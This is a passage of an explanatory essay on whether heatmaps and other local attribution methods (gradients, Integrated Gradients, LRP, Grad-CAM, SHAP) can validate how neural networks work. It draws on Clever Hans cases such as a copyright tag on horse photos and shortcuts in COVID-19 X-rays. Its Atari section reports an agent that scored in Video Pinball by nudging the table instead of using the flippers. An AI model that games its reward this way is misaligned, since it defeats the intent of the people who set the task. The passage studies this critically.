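# Whether heatmaps and other local explanations can validate how a neural network works

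## What a heatmap shows and what validating a mechanism requires

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a colour overlay marking the parts of an image that mattered when a neural network classified it. On a medical scan, for example, the brightest patch might cover the region that most influenced a suggested diagnosis. Heatmaps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. They are a form of *local explanation*, which explains why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves or computes over its whole range of inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, using the terms "outcome explanation" and "model explanation".

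People often want local explanations for a global purpose. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier wants grounds to expect sound answers for future patients, and cares little about the scans already in the test set. Whether heatmaps of single decisions can provide those grounds depends on what their colours represent, so this section first explains the numbers behind them.

### How a classifier produces a score

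A colour image enters a network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 150,528 numbers. The network transforms the list in a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, the usual type in this literature, many layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. These layers output stacks of grids, called feature maps, and each map records where some pattern occurs.

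The last layer outputs a score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$. Training adjusts the weights until the right classes tend to get high scores on labelled examples. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising a ship, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal one.

Attribution methods usually explain a class's score rather than its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented one of the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They preferred scores because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the score for "cat" falls.

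A network gives an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ a score $f(x)$ for the chosen class. A *feature attribution* assigns each feature $x_i$ a number $\phi_i$ for its part in that score, and colouring the pixels by these numbers produces the heatmap. Wang and colleagues point out that there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many attributions fit. Each method adds a further requirement to pick one, and these requirements differ between methods.

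### The main attribution methods

**Gradient.** The simplest attribution is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient at pixel *i* measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly and everything else stayed the same. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. To draw the map, they took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The whole map can be computed in one backward pass through the network.

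The gradient can miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation.

**Gradient times input.** Multiplying by the feature's own value gives

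$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

which is the feature's size times the score's sensitivity to it. In a linear model these products are exactly the terms that add up to the score (apart from the constant). A pixel with the value zero gets zero attribution, whatever its role in the picture.

**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by comparing the input with a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they used a black picture. Their method follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

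$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Each pixel receives its share of the total change in score as the baseline gradually turns into the image. In the flat example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so *x* receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

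**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a quantity of "relevance" that starts at the output and flows back to the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* and $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to neuron *j* in the next layer, then $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ is what *i* contributed to *j*, and the basic rule is

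$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

The rule distributes each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. It conserves relevance, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, $\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x)$.

Bach and colleagues warn that conservation does not guarantee accuracy. In their counterexample, $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ has a score of 1 at the input (1, 1). The natural attribution is (2, −1), since $x_1$ raises the score and $x_2$ lowers it. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms gives (⅔, ⅓), which also sums to 1 but wrongly presents $x_2$ as evidence in favour. Many redistribution rules satisfy conservation, but only some produce sensible maps.

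**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. If $A^k$ is the *k*-th feature map there, with *Z* positions, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The method weights each feature map by how strongly the class score responds to it on average, then adds the weighted maps together. A ReLU removes the negative values, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the class. In VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. Published heatmaps look smooth partly because of this stretching. Selvaraju and colleagues also concede that their map can locate the cat in a photograph and still leave it unclear why the network chose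 "tiger cat".

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected score when only the features in the set *S* are known, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

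where *N* is the set of all features. This is the average change in the expected score when feature *i* becomes known, taken over every order in which one could reveal the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, no other additive attribution has three properties together. The attributions must sum to the prediction, missing features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact computation needs a number of evaluations that doubles with each added feature, so software approximates it, commonly on the assumption that features are independent of one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are anything but.

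Four other methods appear often in this literature. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. LIME switches segments of the image on and off in many combinations, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which produces sharp pictures but hides any evidence against the class.

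The choice of baseline alone can change an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½). From the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changed. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, so a viewer needs to know the baseline to interpret a heatmap. Different methods also often disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey report, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

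### Why local and global come apart

For some models, a single local explanation is also a global one. The gradient of $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ is (2, −1) at every input, so it describes how the function responds to any change anywhere. The gradient and the function's value at one point together determine the function completely.

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (2, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 2). Each gradient correctly describes the function near its own input, but it covers only one of the rule's two cases and doesn't show that the function compares the inputs. The table extends this exercise to other methods, using zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

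| Method | 2x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1) | 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 2) | max at (2, 1) | max at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Shapley values | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Occlusion | (4, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

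For the linear function, every method except the plain gradient gives the same numbers, and dividing them by the inputs recovers the weights 2 and −1. For the maximum, the methods give different results. At (2, 1), the Shapley values (1.5, 0.5) at least show that $x_2$ plays some part. But the linear function $0.75x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has exactly the same Shapley values at that input, so they can't be used to distinguish a weighted sum from a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum of two numbers, where Integrated Gradients attributes the whole result to the smaller input and the Shapley method divides it equally between the two. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

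A local explanation also doesn't show how far from the input it holds. Lundberg and Lee describe a local method as one whose simple explanation should match the model on inputs close to the one it explains. For the maximum at (2, 1), the explanation (1, 0) holds until $x_2$ overtakes $x_1$, then abruptly becomes wrong. The numbers (1, 0) don't show where that boundary is. The boundary is visible in a toy function, but not in a network with 150,528 inputs.

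Trained classifiers show the same split. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that separate species of iris. The linear model uses sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear model uses combinations of width and length that vary from flower to flower. The paper also describes a network that recognises ships, whose heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse in some photographs and the sails or bow in others. The average of these heatmaps is accurate, but it is a blob in the middle of the frame that gives almost no information about how the network recognises ships.

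### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

A heatmap can be good in three different senses, and much confusion comes from evidence for one of them passing as evidence for another.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually influenced the model's output. It does not depend on what people think of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a completely faithful explanation would be the whole model, which no one could take in at a glance. Any heatmap therefore leaves things out, and the practical question is whether any of them matter for the purpose at hand. Most tests of faithfulness alter the image or the network and measure how the score or the map changes.

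*Localization* is the degree to which the map falls on the region that a human annotator marked as relevant. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's brightest point lies on the annotated object and divides hits by trials. In a version that also gives credit when the named object is absent and the map stays dark, Selvaraju and colleagues report 70.58% for Grad-CAM against 60.30% for a rival method. Good localization is useful to anyone who wants to find objects in pictures without drawing boxes by hand, but it is weaker evidence about the network than it looks. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map would mark the water and score a miss, while a map that traced the ship's outline regardless of the network would score a hit. Sundararajan and colleagues report a milder case, in which their method marked pixels on the leaf as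 well as the butterfly in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. The leaf lies outside any box around the butterfly, but it may well have contributed to the prediction.

*Plausibility* is weaker still. It means only that the map looks right to the person viewing it, which is little evidence that the map is correct. In the chapter *Saliency Maps* of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar compares three methods on a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the book. VGG-16 had labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient and SmoothGrad marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. On a bowl of ramen that the network had correctly called "soup bowl", SmoothGrad picked out eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM picked out the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Rejecting the map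 of the book as absurd would mean assuming that the network ignores the book, and the map was supposed to help establish whether it does. Molnar concludes that there is no ground truth to check such maps against, and that viewers can at best reject the ones that obviously make no sense, and even then without much confidence.

That is a fair description for ordinary networks trained on ordinary photographs. Researchers can do better when they have planted a known rule in the model, or when they can change a suspected feature and measure the response. Both methods assess faithfulness without relying on what a viewer finds reasonable.

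### Validation and three claims of rising strength

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it works for acceptable reasons and will keep working in its intended use. Accuracy on a test set is part of that evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it is not enough. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same accidental patterns. A model can therefore score well by relying on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. One classifier, for example, recognised horse photographs by a source tag in the corner. Examining the reasons for a model's answers is meant to reveal problems that test accuracy misses.

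"Reasons" can mean several things, though. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ship" and the heatmap highlights the wheelhouse. Someone might draw three conclusions from this, and they need very different support.

**The region mattered to this prediction.** This claim is about one image, so a heatmap can in principle support it, provided the attribution method has a record of faithfulness. An intervention would be better evidence. It would alter only the wheelhouse and test whether the score for "ship" drops more than when an equally large patch elsewhere is changed. This is better because, as Sarpong and Commey note, most attribution methods compute an association relative to some reference, which amounts to a causal effect only under assumptions that authors rarely state. However, a photograph with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues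 caution that the score may fall for that reason alone. Replacing the wheelhouse with a realistic stretch of sky would be a fairer test.

**The model relies on wheelhouses in general.** This claim requires two kinds of evidence beyond what the claim about one photograph needs. First, the evidence must come from many images that represent the intended use, including ships without wheelhouses and wheelhouse-like structures on land. Second, it must show which property the network responds to, and a heatmap shows only location. The highlighted patch contains windows, white paint, a right angle and a sharp edge against the sky, and the map is the same whichever of these the network responds to. A stack of heatmaps can suggest which properties to test, but telling them apart takes images that vary one property while holding the others fixed, and a measurement of how much the score changes on average.

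**The model computes its answer by a certain mechanism.** A mechanism is the set of internal steps by which the model turns inputs into outputs, described well enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs. For the ship classifier, an account of the mechanism might describe which components respond to hulls, masts and water, how later layers combine these responses, and what happens when they conflict. A valid account should correctly predict the model's output on inputs that nobody used in forming it, especially those where a rival account predicts a different output. Changing a component should also alter the output in the way the account implies. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who advocate heatmaps, describe the ideal explanation as one that extracts the whole causal chain from input to output. They add that it was not available, and that most work settles for scores on pixels.

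The maximum function illustrates the difference between these claims. Suppose that $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ in every test input. A model that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a model that copies $x_1$ then produce identical outputs. Their gradient maps are also identical, (1, 0) on every input, and so are their Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Someone who inspected all the maps could correctly say that $x_1$ mattered to each prediction and that the model relied on $x_1$ throughout the test set, but could not tell which of the two models produced them. Shapley values and occlusion would separate the models, but only because computing them involves running the model on an input outside the test data, such as (0, 1), where $x_2$ is larger and the two models' outputs differ.

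The maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be computed as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. These two networks have different internal steps but give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that an attribution method should give both the same map, so a method that satisfies the axiom cannot distinguish them. Validation does not require distinguishing them, because a user has no reason to prefer one to the other. Failing to distinguish two models is harmful when they agree on everything anyone has tested but diverge in use.

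Finding a fault also takes less evidence than ruling faults out. One confirmed case of a classifier relying on a source tag is reason enough to hold it back, and confirming one takes little more than a good heatmap and a follow-up intervention. A claim that the classifier relies on nothing of the kind, however, has to hold for every input it will receive.

Researchers disagree about how far up this scale heatmaps can reach. Some think heatmaps help validation because they expose faults that accuracy conceals. Others think local explanations should not support validation at all, because they can reassure people without being faithful to the model. A third group thinks validation requires examining the model's components, because only the internal steps determine what happens on new inputs. Experiments or theorems bear on each of the five questions that divide these views: whether a heatmap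 depends on what the network has learned, whether the regions it highlights drive the prediction, whether an attribution predicts how the output changes with the input, whether people can use heatmaps to find faults they did not already suspect, and whether many local explanations together explain the model as a whole.

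## The view that heatmaps help validate a model

Supporters of heatmaps point out that test scores cannot expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature that the training and test data share. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who include several inventors of LRP, call such reliance Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They argue that validation has to examine the grounds for individual decisions to detect this behaviour.

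A toy case shows why a heatmap can help. Let $x_1$ be 1 when a photograph contains a horse and $x_2$ be 1 when it contains a copyright tag, and suppose that the two agree in every available photograph. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then give identical outputs, so no score calculated from those outputs can distinguish them. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their heatmaps differ on any image. Gradient maps could not separate the maximum function from a model that copies $x_1$ because both drew on the same input, whereas a horse and a tag occupy different pixels.

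Enough testing would also expose $g$, since one photograph of a tag without a horse would be sufficient. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that observing a model on independent data is valid in theory, but they object that in practice an image can vary in too many ways for anyone to test them all. A tester who has never noticed the tag also has no reason to try a photograph of the tag without a horse.

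### The tag on the horse photographs

Their best-known example compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. One is a Fisher vector model, an older design that collects statistics on small patterns in eight areas of the picture (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and feeds them to a linear classifier. The other is a deep neural network that they adapted to PASCAL after it had trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

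Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks photographs containing an object above the rest, with 100 as a perfect score. Lapuschkin and colleagues report a mean of 72.12 for the network and 59.99 for the Fisher vector model across all 20 classes. The two models scored nearly the same on horses, at 81.60 and 80.45.

For horses, the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

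The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing images. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. They edited only a few images, but the average heatmap for the whole class was also bright at the bottom left, which suggests that the model generally relied on the tag.

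Tags cannot account for the model's results on the other four-fifths of the horse photographs. Many of those came from show-jumping competitions, and the maps marked the hurdles in them. For boats, the Fisher vector model relied on water in the lower half of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", while the network's map still showed the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Fisher vector design, which gives each of the eight areas its own set of weights, so training can give more weight to one part of the frame. That part of the explanation depends on knowing how the model was built, which a heatmap doesn't show.

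### Agents that play Atari games

The same researchers applied LRP to neural networks that had learned Atari games by trial and error, with the score as their reward. In Video Pinball, a player is supposed to keep the ball in play with the flippers. The trained agent's heatmaps highlighted the ball and certain high-scoring switches, but not the flippers. Watching the corresponding games showed that this was because the agent steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it across the table and ran it through another switch indefinitely. On a real table, a few strong nudges would probably end the game.

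Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that heatmaps let an observer learn from one game what would otherwise take many games to infer. Their evidence here is weaker than for the horse example, because it consists of watching the agent play. Erasing the flippers from the screen would have tested the claim directly, and counting the buttons the agent pressed might have shown much the same thing without a heatmap.

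The researchers used heatmaps to follow how a network learned to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. They saved the network at 200 points during training, gave every saved version the same recorded frames, and measured how much relevance fell on each object relative to its size. They repeated this with six separately trained networks. The ball became prominent first and the paddle soon after. Later, relevance grew at the sides of the wall, where a skilled player digs a tunnel so that the ball can bounce along the top and score quickly.

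They interpret this as the agent developing strategic behaviour, so here the heatmaps support a favourable verdict on the model. Two of their own results limit this support. Plain gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight, so anyone using that method would have missed the change. The fully trained agent could also stall after losing a ball late in the game, pushing the paddle against the side until a random action released it, and heatmaps of successful play do not reveal this kind of flaw.

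### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many of these networks had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources, however trivial, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

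They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the US National Institutes of Health. They assembled another from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, and tested networks trained on each dataset against the other. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

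In this case, the failure showed up on outside data, and heatmaps helped the researchers identify its cause. They used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, but they also frequently highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side, and arrows left over from publication figures.

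To check these findings, the team then trained generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generated images differed from the originals in the cloudiness of the lungs, but also in the letters and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class, so the alterations included most of the features the classifiers used.

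Editing the images directly gave the clearest confirmation. Replacing the letter marker on a negative image with one from a positive image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive image only to about 99%, so the marker was far from the network's only evidence. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the estimate, though it stayed below 1%. DeGrave reports that the same edits on a random sample of X-rays confirmed both effects.

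The team cropped every image to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the networks, but performance on outside data did not improve, probably because many other shortcuts remained. Training instead on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period raised the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the new training set was about a twentieth of the size.

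Some shortcuts may also work at new hospitals. In both datasets a higher proportion of men had COVID-19, and a network can infer sex from a chest X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that even a good result on outside data can hide a fault, and they call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. They estimate from these results, not from a direct measurement, that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. In the university's announcement, the Allen School (2021) went further and said that the models ignored clinically significant indicators. Some of the heatmaps marked the lungs, so they don't support so strong a statement.

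### Later cases

Researchers have since reported similar faults in models that learn without labels for a specific task. Developers build many classifiers on such models, so one fault can spread to all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), again including Samek and Müller, used a variant of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, treated COVID-positive X-rays as similar because of text annotations on both images. A classifier built on this model had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but it wrongly classified 40% of the COVID-negative images as positive in the more varied of its two data sources.

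The same study includes an industrial example in which a heatmap led to a successful test under new conditions. A simple defect detector measured how far a product photograph differed, pixel by pixel, from photographs of sound products. Its heatmaps mostly marked the defects, but also some of the background. When the researchers divided the relevance between coarse and fine image detail, they found that the background relevance came mainly from the finest detail. They then switched to resizing software that smooths such detail away, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality improved. This comes closer to explaining a mechanism than the horse study does, but the detector was a short, known formula. The researchers could therefore work out why losing fine detail would lower its scores, which is rarely possible with a deep network.

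Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. Before training, software removed the skull from each scan, a routine step that leaves a sharp edge around the brain. LRP maps mostly highlighted that edge. The team then converted the scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on them. Accuracy was 78% to 82%, close to the 82% for ordinary scans without the skull. Accuracy on ordinary scans with the skull left in was 71%.

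Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, but the evidence is less decisive than for the horses. The new networks show that shape is enough to reach that accuracy, but not that the original networks used only shape. The maps of the two groups were similar but not identical (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58). Brain shape also reflects the tissue loss that Alzheimer's causes, so whether the outline is a spurious feature is partly a medical question that a heatmap can't settle.

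### What a confirmed fault proves

In the horse study, a heatmap highlighted a tag in the corner of an image, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag. Edits to the images confirmed this and refuted the claim that the model recognised horses in a sound way. The edits provided most of the evidence. If cutting out the tag had left the classifier's answer unchanged, the highlighted corner would have been evidence against the heatmap, not the classifier. Even an unreliable heatmap can be useful for suggesting what to test, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary experiment.

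Neither the horse study nor the X-ray study established a whole mechanism. Nobody worked out how the Fisher vector model combines a tag, a hurdle and an animal, or what it would answer when they conflict. In the X-ray study, researchers correctly identified the letter markers as a shortcut but could not predict what the networks would use once the markers were cropped out. An account of the mechanism should allow that kind of prediction.

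A reassuring heatmap is also weaker evidence than an alarming one. According to DeGrave, earlier teams with similarly flawed COVID-19 data had published heatmaps for only one to three X-rays each and noted no shortcuts. The PASCAL network whose maps marked horse and rider recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. The researchers missed this when they read its heatmaps by eye and found it only by clustering them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which belongs to the same tradition, acknowledges that individual heatmaps cannot show that a model consistently avoids Clever Hans behaviour, because many inputs don't contain the misleading feature.

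Lapuschkin and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no full causal account was yet available, and they never claimed to have recovered a whole mechanism. They note that computing a heatmap does not require understanding each neuron. They compare heatmaps with the usual practice, in which a developer checks the test score and learns nothing about the strategy behind it. Their case against relying on the score alone is strong, since the horse classifier had passed the usual test and a heatmap revealed its fault. They also admit that reading heatmaps one at a time is slow and laborious, and DeGrave and colleagues recommend examining a large sample of images with the help of medical experts.

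Even with a large sample, finding no faults would justify approving a model only if we knew how often heatmaps miss them. We can't estimate that rate from only the cases where heatmaps found a fault.

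## The view that local explanations should not support validation

Critics of after-the-fact explanations think that a hospital that inspects hundreds of heatmaps and finds nothing alarming has hardly any reason to approve a classifier. They accept that heatmaps have exposed faults such as the copyright tag. But they argue that a heatmap doesn't show how the model uses the regions it marks, and that people assume it uses them in whatever way seems sensible to them. Some of these critics want developers to build models that people can read directly. Others want medicine to judge models by strict testing, as it judges drugs.

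The complaint applies even to a heatmap that correctly marks what influenced the score. It therefore doesn't depend on the experiments in which some maps barely changed after researchers randomized a network's weights, or on the theorem that limits what people can infer from attributions about the effect of changing an input.

### Where, not what

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky. The heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Papers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see that essentially the same map would "explain" an absurd answer equally well. Rudin adds that the maps could match even if the model were always wrong.

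A heatmap can show a clinician which patch of a lung image mattered, but the clinician has to guess which property of the patch the network used, such as cloudy tissue or the scanner's contrast setting. Critics in medicine call this the interpretability gap. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) attributes the point to *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam 2021). People tend to confirm what they already believe, so the clinician will probably assume that the network used the sign a clinician would use. If a sound network and a faulty one produce the same map, the clinician could then approve both.

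In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) concede the point for images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, they write, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. But they observe that the problem mostly affects data such as pixels, which mean nothing individually. Each feature in a patient's health record has a name, so if an attribution singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can at least consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction.

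If heatmaps convey what a network responds to, they should help people predict its answers. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 participants and a network that recognised 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results and predicted whether it would find the cat or horse in the new one. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Those who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others and 50% for guessing. The maps drew attention to image features that the network was sensitive to, but knowing these features barely helped people predict its output. This small study tested only one attribution method, and participants saw only a dozen maps at a time, so it doesn't show what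 an expert could learn from thousands.

Holm suggests narrowing the gap with text that states which features of the highlighted area were significant to the model's output. That would answer the clinician's question only if the text were faithful to the model, and this is no easier to check for text than for a heatmap.

### One map for three rules

Identifying the features a model uses doesn't show how the model combines them. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 when an X-ray shows one sign of a disease and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ does the same for a second sign. One model requires both signs and computes $x_1 x_2$. Another requires at least one and computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. A third computes the average, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. All three output 1 for a patient with both signs and 0 for a patient with neither.

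Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as its baseline and (1, 1) as its input, follows the line on which both features equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ along that line is $\alpha$ for "and", $1 - \alpha$ for "or" and ½ for the average. Each of these averages ½ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and the same holds for $x_2$, so the three models get the same map, (½, ½). But for a patient with only one sign, "and" outputs 0, "or" outputs 1 and the average outputs ½, so a doctor who had seen only the map could not tell whether the model would clear this patient, diagnose the disease or give an output halfway between.

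| Rule | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Gradient | Occlusion | Output with one sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And: x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Or: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Average: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ |

The Shapley values coincide too, because any method that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features alike must produce halves here. The gradient and occlusion don't satisfy both conditions, and either of them separates the three rules. But neither can separate "and" from the function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ at (1, 1), even though the new function outputs −1 instead of 0 for a patient with neither sign. Integrated Gradients does tell those two apart, giving (1, 1) for the new function. So a reader would do better with several methods than with one.

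Several maps from a single method can also show which rule the model uses. For a patient with only the first sign, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for "and", (1, 0) for "or" and (½, 0) for the average. But this requires an X-ray with one sign and not the other. If the signs always occur together in the available images, someone has to make such an X-ray, and once it exists, the model's output on it is enough to identify the rule without any map.

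The example therefore shows only that one map from one method can fail, and anyone who knows which rules to compare can get around that failure. This is much harder with real networks. Testing four inputs is enough to identify any rule for two features that are each either present or absent, but thirty such features have more than a billion combinations, and someone reading the map has no list of three candidate rules to choose from.

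### Features that carry no information about the label

A heatmap can also be faithful to the model and still mislead a reader about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, demonstrate this with an example that Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014. The label *y* is a signal *z*, which is either 1 or −1. The first feature records the signal mixed with noise, and the second records the noise alone:

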